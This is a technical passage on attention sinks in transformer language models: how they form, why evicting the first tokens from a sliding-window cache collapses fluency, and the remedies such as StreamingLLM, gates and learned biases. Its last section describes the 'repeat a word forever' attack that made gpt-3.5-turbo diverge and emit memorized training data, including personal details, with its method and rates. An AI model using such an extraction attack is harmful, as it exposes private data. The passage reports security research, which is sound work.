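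A long hidden state also helps during training because its direction is harder to change. Peng and colleagues show that a small change to a hidden state moves its normalized copy by about δ/r, where δ is the part of the change perpendicular to the hidden state and r is the root mean square of the state's entries. If r is 100, a given change has a hundredth of the effect it would have at r = 1. The first token's direction stays steady while the rest of the model is still changing, so heads can learn to rely on it.

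Full stops and line breaks may become sinks in the same way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that in early layers many heads attend from such a token mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. Its attention output then comes almost entirely from the token itself, even though the causal mask also lets it attend to earlier tokens.

### Creating a sink at another position

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated three features of the first token: it is often a BOS token, it has the first rotary index, and it can attend only to itself. They used 100 texts of 64 tokens and the usual threshold of 0.3. For a later token, they averaged attention only over the tokens that can attend to it. A head can have two sinks at this threshold, so the rates for two positions may add up to more than 100%.

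One experiment swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in the three models that use a BOS token. In Llama 2 7B, the BOS token was still a sink there, with a rate of 75.97%, but the ordinary token now in first position had a rate of 91.78%. Llama 3.2 3B also had two sinks, with rates of 43.12% and 88.56%. Evidently, both the BOS token and the first position can produce a sink.

They ran the other two tests on five models, without BOS tokens. In one, they rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. In the other, they forced token 16 to attend only to itself in every layer.

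| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, new rotary index | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.05% | 92.73% | 0.73% | 83.97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.18% | 91.33% | 0.12% | 74.24% |
| Qwen2 7B | 81.73% | 79.31% | 0.00% | 50.85% |
| Pythia 1B | 73.37% | 75.47% | 0.00% | 47.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.43% | 15.25% | 3.73% | 15.09% |

Changing the rotary index had little effect except in Mistral, where the sink rate rose. The test changed only one token's key, so it does not rule out every influence of rotary encoding. Forcing a token to attend only to itself had a far larger effect. This isolates the token in the same way the mask isolates the first token, without changing the token's identity or rotary index. Li and colleagues got the same result when they blocked token 10 from attending to earlier tokens in Llama 2 7B and Llama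 3 8B.

Forcing self-attention matters mainly in early layers, which also fits the two-layer circuit. When Kiya and colleagues forced it in only three early layers, they got 90% to 93% of the full effect in each model. Forcing it in three middle or late layers had almost no effect.

The artificial sink is weaker than a natural one. When the threshold is raised to 0.5, the rate for token 16 in Llama 2 7B is only 0.95%, against 53.56% for the first token in the same runs. This would be expected if normalization gives both tokens nearly the same key, because later tokens would then divide their attention about equally between the two, and neither could get much more than half. The first token has an advantage because tokens 2 to 15 can attend to it but not to token 16.

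Mistral 7B fits the account poorly. Without a BOS token it has almost no sink on the first token, and isolating token 16 raised the sink rate there to only 15.09%. When Kiya and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 16, most of the sink moved with it. The rate at position 16 was 63.76%, and the rate at the first position fell from 98.33% to 16.75%. Mistral's sink seems to depend on the BOS token itself, much as it does in the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a BOS token at the front of every chunk.

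Ruscio and colleagues think that Llama depends on the BOS token too. When they replaced it with a random uncommon token in Llama 3.2 1B, no head gave the first position more than 5% of its attention on average. But Peng and colleagues measured a sink rate of 79.49% in the same model without the BOS token, compared with 90.32% with it, and the two rates differed by less than one point from the third layer on. Tests on whole vocabularies by Sun, Canziani and colleagues also contradict the finding, at least for other Llama models. And when Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to a later position, the strongest head still gave the first position 59% of its attention. So in Llama models, the BOS token strengthens the sink in the first two layers, but the sink in later layers does not depend on it.

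### The route in GPT-2

GPT-2's sink forms from the position vector that the model adds to the first token's embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how this happens in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters.

Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned bias b to every query in a head. Leaving aside the bias in the keys and the division by √d, the score between a token with query q + b and a token with key k is

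(q + b) · k = q · k + b · k

The term b · k doesn't depend on which token is attending, so it raises or lowers a given key's score equally for every attending token. This term is exceptionally large for the first token's key. The first layer's MLP converts the first position vector into a signal with very large values in columns 138, 378 and 447. In most heads, the key weights map these columns onto a direction that matches the query bias.

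Ran-Milo and colleagues changed each part in turn on 300 texts of 40 tokens, including English, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11. Evenly spread attention would give the first token about 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token gets the second position's vector | 0.017 |
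| No position vectors | 0.099 |
| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights set to zero for the three columns | 0.367 |
| Key weights set to zero for three random columns | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, whether the first token becomes a sink depends almost entirely on its position vector and very little on its embedding. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the signal the MLP produces from the vector, not to the vector itself. When the first token has the second position's vector, its sink disappears even though it still attends only to itself, so the isolation that creates sinks in Llama is not enough in GPT-2. Some attention remains on the first token when the query biases are zero,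 so the circuit must have parts that Ran-Milo and colleagues did not find.

### A single column that triggers massive activations

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines the input to the MLP that produces massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, column 894 of the first token's normalized hidden state had a value of 8.81, while every other column was below 2 in magnitude. In the other tokens of the same text, column 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0.

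To test whether this column matters, they gave the MLP random numbers as input. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in column 894, but not when it was in column 0 or 1742. If one input column has a very large value x, the MLP's output grows roughly as x², and its direction depends on which neurons respond to that column. Column 894 produces massive activations because nearly all of the resulting output comes from neuron 1417, whose output vector is itself concentrated in a few columns.

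Mao and colleagues found a similar column in five more models. The table counts layers from one.

| Model | Layer | Triggering column | Sign of the trigger | Main neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
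| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |

Li and colleagues had already found neuron 7890 in Llama 2 7B by examining the size of its weights, so two different methods led to the same neuron.

Mao and colleagues' own intervention suggests that column 894 has less control over massive activations than they describe. On ten sentences, they overwrote the column in the first token and measured that token's average share of attention in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the original value and stayed there when they set the column to zero. It dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 or below. A large value in this column is enough to trigger massive activations, but the sink persists without it, presumably because other columns also drive the neuron. A strongly negative value can override them, though the first token still keeps nearly half of the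 attention.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues' explanation of how the values grow assumes that the neurons' activation function barely changes its input for the first token. Mao and colleagues tested this by comparing the function's inputs and outputs across all the neurons in the MLP. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. In both groups' derivations, the values grow with the square of the input, but the simple formula (s · h)² fits Llama 2 7B much better than Qwen.

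### What differs between models

The causal mask isolates the first token in every model of this kind, and in all five models that Kiya and colleagues tested, isolating another token made that token more of a sink. The later steps vary much more between models, including in the depth at which the sink becomes prominent. Peng and colleagues found that in Qwen3 4B this happens only after layer 7, where the first token's hidden state also grows sharply.

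A sink can form without MLPs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with extra attention layers in place of its MLPs. Its sink rate was 73.9%, compared with 46.0% in the standard model. The modified model's massive activations were smaller, peaking at 637 instead of 3,818, and built up over many layers instead of appearing in one.

A sink also does not require very large values. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters that reserved 16 columns of the hidden state for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. At one learning rate, the sink rate was about 71%, compared with 54% in the standard model, although the first token's hidden state had a much smaller norm. Reserving the columns already distinguishes the first token and removes most of its content. Ordinary models have to learn to do both, and very large values are one way to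 do so.

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no universal circuit produces sinks, since other models have sinks but lack one or more of the parts that GPT-2 uses. A method that reduces sinks in one model may therefore not work in another. Setting the query biases to zero more than halves the attention on GPT-2's first token, but Llama models have no query biases. Changing the architecture before training may not prevent sinks either, because the model may learn to form them using other parts.

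## Why fluency collapses when the first tokens leave the cache

Evicting the first tokens from a sliding window ruins prediction almost completely in some of the models Xiao and colleagues tested. Losing the attention sink explains much of this damage, but the same eviction harms other models with sinks only modestly.

### The founding experiment

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens, and compared three ways of filling the cache:

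| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing four recent tokens in the cache with the first four tokens of the book reduced perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40. Using line breaks in place of those first four tokens worked nearly as well, so their content hardly mattered.

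The failure begins when the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens drop out. In one set of runs, Llama 2's cache held 2,048 tokens, half the length of the model's training texts, so perplexity jumped while the text was still shorter than those the model was trained on.

Chat models fail the same way. Xiao and colleagues joined the questions and answers of ARC, a school science test, into one long stream and gave it to Llama 2 7B Chat with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The model got 3.58% of the easier questions right, versus 71.25% when given each question separately. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache raised its score to 71.34%. The 70B model fell from 91.29% to 0.12% and recovered to 91.37%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

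### The argument from the denominator

Xiao and colleagues trace the failure to the denominator of the softmax. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. In most heads, tokens put a large part of their attention on the sink.
2. When the sink leaves the cache, the softmax hands its share to the remaining tokens.
3. The heads' outputs then differ greatly from any that occurred in training.
4. The later layers can't turn such outputs into good predictions.

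Measurements support the first of these. In Llama 2 7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gives more than half of its attention to the first token, except in the lowest two layers.

The redistribution follows from the formula alone. As *PeekKV* (2026) points out, evicting the sink removes its term from the denominator and leaves the other tokens' numerators unchanged. In the earlier example with ten keys, the sink contributed 403.4 to a denominator of 412.4. Without the sink, the denominator is 9, and each of the other nine tokens' share of the attention rises from 0.24% to 11.1%.

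How much this changes the head's output depends on the sink's value vector. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) splits the output into the parts contributed by kept and evicted tokens. If β is the share of attention on the evicted tokens, v their average value weighted by attention, o the output with the full cache and o′ the output after eviction, then

o = (1 − β) o′ + β v

and therefore

o′ = (o − β v) / (1 − β)

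If the sink's value is close to zero, this reduces to o / (1 − β). The output keeps its direction and grows by a factor of 412.4/9, or about 46. A head that was adding almost nothing to the hidden state now adds the plain average of nine tokens that had received little attention. The example is extreme, but removing a sink with 90% of the attention would still make the output ten times larger, and removing one with 50% would double it.

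If the sink's value is not close to zero, the output also loses the sink's contribution. *DropKV* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which evicting a single token shifts the output by β(o − v) / (1 − β), where β is the token's attention weight, o is the head's output before eviction, and v is the token's value. The output therefore stays the same if the token's value equals it, however much attention the token gets. In a head that is otherwise switched off, a sink comes close to this only while its value and the output are both near zero, and eviction greatly magnifies even a small difference between them when β is close to 1.

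Normalization doesn't correct this error, because it rescales the hidden state as a whole, while eviction changes the proportions in which that state combines attention outputs with everything else. The error should also spread, because the model computes each new token's keys and values from a distorted hidden state and caches them. After another 1,024 tokens, a 1,024-token cache would contain only distorted keys and values.

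### Removing the sink without evicting it

If the argument is right, a model should also fail when its sink stops working, even if the token stays in the cache. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the massive activations in Llama 2 at the layer where they first appear and leaving everything else unchanged. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

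| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations raised the 13B model's perplexity on books from 7.16 to 4,759. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations made no difference. Xiao and colleagues found a similar perplexity, 5,158, after evicting the first tokens from the cache, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

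The means came from 100 other texts, so they contained nothing about the current text, yet they worked as well as the original values. The model therefore needs a constant from these entries. This agrees with the line-break result and rules out the idea that the first tokens matter because the model stores information about the text there.

Zeroing the massive activations makes both the sink's key and its value ordinary, so the experiment does not establish that the denominator causes the harm. The harm could come from attention moving to other tokens, or from losing the nearly constant vector that the sink's value adds to each head's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasize the constant vector, while Xiao and colleagues emphasize the denominator.

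### Starting the window afresh

A slow way to use a sliding window without collapse is to discard the cache for every new token and rerun the model on the last 1,024 tokens, as if they were a complete text. Xiao and colleagues found that this keeps perplexity low, at about the same level as keeping the first four tokens.

This is informative because the model has the same recent tokens available as in the window that failed. But the oldest of them is now the first token, so it attends only to itself, and the experiments on how sinks form indicate that it becomes the new sink. In the ordinary sliding window, the oldest remaining token can't become a sink this way, because the model computed its key and value when it could still attend to earlier tokens and never updates them.

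Recomputation changes every hidden state in the window, so it isolates the sink less cleanly than the tests on massive activations do. But it does show that having too little text isn't why the model fails.

### Small models trained with a sink of their own

Xiao and colleagues also trained four versions of a 160-million-parameter model, following the recipe for Pythia, a family of open research models. One version used ordinary softmax, and another used Miller's formula, whose extra 1 in the denominator acts as an imaginary token. The third had one learned sink token at the start of every training text, and the fourth had two. The table gives each version's perplexity on a book, using a cache of 1,024 tokens.

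| Version | No initial tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two learned sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

The table counts added tokens among the initial ones, so the first column for Miller's formula apparently omits the extra 1 and restores ordinary softmax in a model trained without it. If so, the perplexity of 29,214 is the best evidence that the collapse comes from the softmax denominator. The extra 1 acts as an imaginary token with a value of zero, so removing it changes a head's output only by increasing the weights on the other tokens. With the 1 restored but no real initial tokens, perplexity is 19.90. The remaining gap to 18.01 indicates that the model still uses the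 first real tokens as sinks to some extent. In normal use the 1 is part of the formula, so it can't leave the cache.

A learned sink token works better. Keeping that one token is enough for a perplexity of 18.01, and the model did about as well as the ordinary one on seven standard benchmarks. Adding a second sink token brought no benefit, and the cache then had to keep both. The number of tokens the cache must keep is evidently learned in training.

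A dedicated sink also makes the model more fragile. Without any initial tokens, perplexity rises by about half in the ordinary model but to 1,235 in the model with one sink token. Every training text for the second model included the sink token, so the model was never trained to predict without it.

### Models that suffer less

If losing the sink were always fatal, the ordinary 160M model would have failed too. Larger models also vary greatly. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity over 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others:

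| Model | No initial tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Evicting the first tokens raises perplexity by 48% in Falcon and 79% in Pythia, which is a real loss but not a collapse. Perplexity rises 31-fold in MPT and 350-fold in Llama 2. Position encoding doesn't explain these differences, because Falcon, Pythia and Llama 2 all use rotary encoding. MPT uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. The sink rate doesn't seem to explain the differences either, because Pythia 1B had a rate of 73% on the first token in tests by Kiya and colleagues, yet the Pythia models tolerate eviction fairly well.

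The location of the other sinks may matter more. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token in MPT and Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B, they also occur on one later token. A sliding window permanently evicts all of these tokens. In Falcon 40B, massive activations also occur on punctuation and on words such as "of", some of which may still be in the window and could absorb part of the attention. This would explain why Falcon does better than MPT and Llama 2 if the 7B and 40B Falcon models are alike, but it would not explain Pythia's results.

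Xiao and colleagues say that keeping one or two initial tokens in the cache does not fully restore a model's fluency. Their figures support this only for Llama 2, since the other three models recover with a single token. Xiao and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to the random tokens at the start of most of Llama 2's training chunks. It is unclear why this explanation would not also apply to the other models.

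Mistral 7B fits the argument less well. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from texts of up to 64 tokens, Mistral's sink rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, and its loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, which lowers perplexity by about 5%. Llama 3.1 8B kept its sink, at a rate of 89.40%, and its loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention. If the BOS token regularly falls outside the window during training, the model has to learn to predict without it.

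Mistral's result shows that a model that normally has a strong sink can still predict well without one. It doesn't show that Mistral would stay fluent after an eviction, because the BOS token was missing from the start. An eviction leaves a cache whose keys and values were all computed with the sink present, whereas in this test none of them were.

The collapse therefore depends on how the model was trained as much as on the sink. It is worst when the first tokens were always visible in training and hold the only sinks, because the model was never trained to work without them and nothing else in the window can replace them. The cached keys and values worsen the collapse by preventing a new sink from forming at the front of the window.

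### Keeping four tokens

For a model that is already trained, the simplest remedy is to keep the sink in the cache. StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' version of this, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and slides the window over the rest. With this method, Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models remained stable over 4 million tokens and generated each new token up to 22 times as fast as they would have by recomputing the window.

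The method also has to renumber positions. If the newest token is number 50,000 in the text, its distance from the first token is far beyond anything in Llama 2's training. The software therefore numbers tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the text. When tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 are in the cache and token 9 comes next, it numbers them 0 to 7. With rotary encoding, this requires storing the keys before rotation and rotating them at every step.

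Xiao and colleagues describe renumbering the positions as crucial. This fits the denominator argument, because keeping the sink in the cache helps only if it also receives high attention scores, and a model has learned to produce those scores only at the distances that occurred in training.

### Sinks that can't leave the cache

Developers can instead give each head a way to discard attention without placing it on a token. Su and colleagues say the systematic effort to remove sinks began around 2025, and developers have since built two of the methods into widely used open models.

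OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every head, which lets the head pay no attention to any token. Writing b for the bias,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

Miller's formula is the special case b = 0. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model computes the bias's share of attention along with the tokens' shares, then discards it without rescaling them. Suppose a head has learned b = 6 and nine tokens score 0. The tokens share 2.2% of the attention, as in the earlier example, but the other 97.8% now goes to the bias, a parameter that cannot be evicted. Evicting the oldest token lowers the denominator from 412.4 to 411.4, so the remaining weights barely change.

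Half of the layers in gpt-oss have a second safeguard. They attend only to the last 128 tokens during both training and inference, so the model has always had to work without the first token in those layers.

It is less clear whether the bias has replaced the first token in the other half of the layers, which can attend to the whole text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that sinks in gpt-oss grow and shrink from layer to layer, perhaps because these layers alternate with ones that can't attend to the whole text. It argues that the bias has a score but no value, so the model still needs massive activations on the BOS token to add a constant to a head's output. But *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) found a sink on the first token in only 2.9% of heads in the 20B model, with almost none in any layer, so by its figures the bias has mostly replaced the first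 token.

Alibaba's Qwen team uses a gate. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state. A head can then switch itself off by closing its gate, whatever its attention weights are. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each:

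| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On head outputs, same for every text and token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

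The last row is the most informative about the cause. A gate that can't close more than halfway still improves perplexity but leaves the sink almost untouched. A gate on the values can't respond to the token that is attending, and a shared gate can't switch off one head at a time, so a sink is still useful in both cases. These comparisons fit the view that a sink lets individual heads switch off for individual tokens. The gate on the values also removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which is further evidence that sinks don't need massive activations.

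Qiu and colleagues then extended models trained on texts of 32,000 tokens to 128,000 by changing the rotary angles. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the gated and ordinary models had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.77 and 79.50). At 128,000 tokens after the change, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. They suggest that changing the angles disturbs the attention scores that sinks depend on. If so, this would be a milder problem related to the collapse after eviction. The sink would stay in the cache but attract the wrong amount of attention.

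### How common sinks are in newer models

Park and colleagues measured the share of heads with a sink on the first token in 11 open models, using texts of 2,048 tokens and the usual threshold of 0.3. Eight of them show the range:

| Model | Change to attention | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | upper limit on scores | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | normalized queries and keys | 54.8% |
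| Gemma 3 4B | normalized queries and keys | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | gate | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | gate | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss 20B | learned bias | 2.9% |

The models differ in much more than the listed change, and Qwen2.5 has a fairly low rate without any of these changes. Still, only the gate and the learned bias appear with rates close to zero, and these are the two changes that let a head produce almost no output without a sink. Normalizing the queries and keys, or limiting the attention scores, only narrows the range of those scores.

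Many newer models also restrict how far some of their layers can attend. Gemma 3 4B alternates between full attention and a window of 1,024 tokens. In Qwen3.5, most layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes the same design on a larger scale in Kimi K3, a model with a context of one million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use gated full attention. The linear layers have no individual tokens to evict, so the problem arises only in the full-attention layers.

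Rizwan and colleagues also trained four models of about a million parameters to test these designs, but the gate did not reduce the sink as it had for Qiu and colleagues. Rizwan and colleagues accept that scale may explain the difference, and results from models 15,000 times smaller are weak evidence against the larger experiment.

Models with a gate or a learned bias should be able to lose their first token from the cache without harm. Park and colleagues evicted tokens from several such models, but every method they compared kept the first token, so their results do not test this prediction.

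### Fluency without memory

Keeping the sink restores fluent prediction from recent text, but it does not recover text evicted from the window. Xiao and colleagues gave a long-context version of Llama 2 7B a stream of short lines of information and asked about lines at various distances. With the first 4 and the last 2,044 tokens in the cache, the model answered 75.30% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. With a cache twice as large, accuracy was 68.20% at 3,450 tokens and zero at 4,600. The model computed keys and values for tokens still in the window while the evicted line was available, but these evidently did not preserve enough of the line to answer a question.

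For the same reason, StreamingLLM does poorly on long documents. On questions about stories, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 11.6 with the first 4 and last 3,496 tokens in the cache, and 18.2 with the first 1,750 and last 1,750. The improvement came from keeping more of the beginning of the input, which contained material the model needed, and not from sinks.

The loss is about as large in models that barely have a sink. Park and colleagues kept the first token and a recent window, about 2,000 of the roughly 8,000 tokens in each RULER text. Llama 3.1 8B then retained 40.1% of its full-cache score, Qwen3.5 9B 42.9% and gpt-oss 20B 39.3%. With their own method, which keeps the tokens whose values differ most from the average, the models retained 88.1%, 95.6% and 91.3% using the same amount of memory.

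A sliding window can cause a collapse that the sink doesn't explain, so a sudden failure is not enough to identify the sink as the cause. On mathematics problems, Park and colleagues limited the cache to a quarter of the average length of a solution. When the cache kept the first token and the most recent ones, Qwen3.5 9B retained only 2.2% of its normal accuracy, against 92.1% with their method. This model has almost no sink, and its first token never left the cache. The 4B version did just as badly, and they report that the format of its answers broke down.

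## What happens when a model is told to repeat one word

An unusual request can cause the second failure without any change to the cache. Nasr and colleagues discovered it in July 2023 when they told gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, to repeat "poem" forever. Much of what the model wrote after the repetitions was nonsense, and only about 3% of the tokens belonged to passages that the researchers could match to existing web text. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* nevertheless describes the output as huge reams of training data.

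### Four events and an opposite failure

News reports tend to merge four events:

1. The model stops repeating the word.
2. It goes on to produce unrelated text, which may be fluent or nonsensical.
3. Some of that text is copied from the training data.
4. Some of the copied text is private.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Nasr, Rando and colleagues call an output divergent if the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it but keeps generating text. A model that refuses the request has not diverged, and neither has one that repeats the word until it reaches the length limit. Divergent text may or may not be copied from training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in its divergent outputs came from training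 data.

Models also fail in the opposite way, by falling into an unrequested loop. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a post on Dropbox's engineering blog, describes a prompt with two questions separated by thousands of repetitions of "dog". GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second, about the meaning of life, with "It is to be a good person." It then repeated that sentence until it reached its length limit. In another test, GPT-4 responded to a repeated phrase with Bible verses and then got stuck on one verse. A single output can therefore contain both failures, but abandoning a repetition and getting stuck in one need different explanations.

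### How much models copy under ordinary prompting

Testing whether repetition makes a model copy more requires a baseline. Nasr and colleagues had each open model continue five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens. They then counted the tokens that belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. Since a chat model doesn't simply continue a user's text, they asked gpt-3.5-turbo to write out the snippet and continue it, and collected 50 million tokens.

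| Model | Prompt | Share of tokens copied |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | snippet | 1.438% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | snippet | 0.852% |
| LLaMA 65B | snippet | 0.789% |
| Pythia 6.9B | snippet | 0.548% |
| Mistral 7B | snippet | 0.515% |
| Falcon 40B | snippet | 0.122% |
| OPT 1.3B | snippet | 0.031% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | snippet | 0.02% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | repeat a word | about 3% |

Larger models usually copied more than smaller ones from the same family. LLaMA's rate rose from 0.294% at 7 billion parameters to 0.789% at 65 billion. In the snippet test, gpt-3.5-turbo copied less than OPT 1.3B, a far weaker model. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but isn't trained for conversation, copied about 40 times as much as gpt-3.5-turbo. This suggested that the chat model had also memorized a lot of text and that chat training hid it.

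Asking the chat model to repeat a word made it emit training data about 150 times as often, at more than three times the instruct model's rate. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, reports that the rate exceeded 5% in the researchers' strongest configuration.

### Matching the output to the web

OpenAI has not published the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, so Nasr and colleagues could not check the outputs against it. As a substitute, they merged four public training sets, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, into 9 terabytes of text. They applied the same 50-token minimum and excluded passages with very little variety, such as long runs of spaces or lists of numbers.

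Scanning all 9 terabytes for every passage would take far too long, so the researchers used a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a search can rule out half of it at each step, and even 9 trillion entries need only about 43 steps. The array took up 45 terabytes, and all the searches in the paper took three weeks on one large machine.

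This method misses any training text that isn't in the four datasets. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found copied passages in 150 of them, while the automatic search had found only 70. Part of the gap may be because the manual search also accepted passages that were nearly word for word. The researchers estimated that doubling the size of the collection would turn up only about 20% more matches, based on how the number of matches had grown with dataset size.

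### What the model produced

Nasr and colleagues extracted over 10,000 different memorized passages for $200 in fees. The 2025 version of the paper reports 27,171 for the same sum. The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000 characters, and several hundred others had over 1,000. Many of the extracted passages were standard texts common on the web, such as copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. Others were far more specific, including the abstract of an article in *Nature*, the whole of "The Raven" and a bitcoin address. A bitcoin address is a long random string, so the model is very unlikely to have produced it by chance.

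The model produced 93% of the passages only once. When most passages found so far are unique, most further ones will be new too, and Good–Turing estimation uses this to estimate how many remain. It gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The researchers consider this far too low, because on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the method became accurate only after about 500 million sequences had been found. If ChatGPT's total grows with further queries as GPT-Neo's does, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, it would reach hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

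The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal information: phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles, URLs, names and birthdays. They then looked up each candidate in the 9 terabytes of data to separate copied details from invented ones. Of the outputs tested, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. Among outputs with details that looked personal, the details were real in 85.8% of cases.

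The 16.9% is a share of outputs that the researchers deliberately provoked, not of ordinary conversations. It also covers much that isn't private in the everyday sense, since a company's fax number would count. It amounts to about 2,500 outputs, yet the researchers say that dozens of people were affected. In a narrower count in the 2025 version, limited to phone numbers and email addresses, 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs (9.5%) contained them.

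### Checking that the text came from pre-training

A match with text on the web suggests that a passage was in the training data, but it does not show at which stage the model learned the passage. Nasr and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. They gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens and recorded whether it produced the missing tokens.

The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly and came within five tokens of the original on another 4%. It had produced all of these passages earlier, so it failed more than 90% of the time on text it had certainly memorized. Given the same beginnings, the instruct model completed 75% exactly, and 84% with at most five words wrong.

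OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the passages they share most likely come from their common pre-training. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not described how it made either model. The kind of text supports it, since website terms and bibliographies are common on the web and would be odd choices for teaching a model to converse.

The result also affects how developers should test for memorization. The usual test, for discoverable memorization, works the same way and can miss nearly all the text a chat model has memorized.

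In base models, the test gives a better idea of what an outsider could extract. Nasr and colleagues compared the two kinds of memorization in GPT-Neo 6B, using training sequences that earlier researchers had tested. They generated several hundred billion tokens from random snippets to see which of these sequences an outsider could extract.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
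| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

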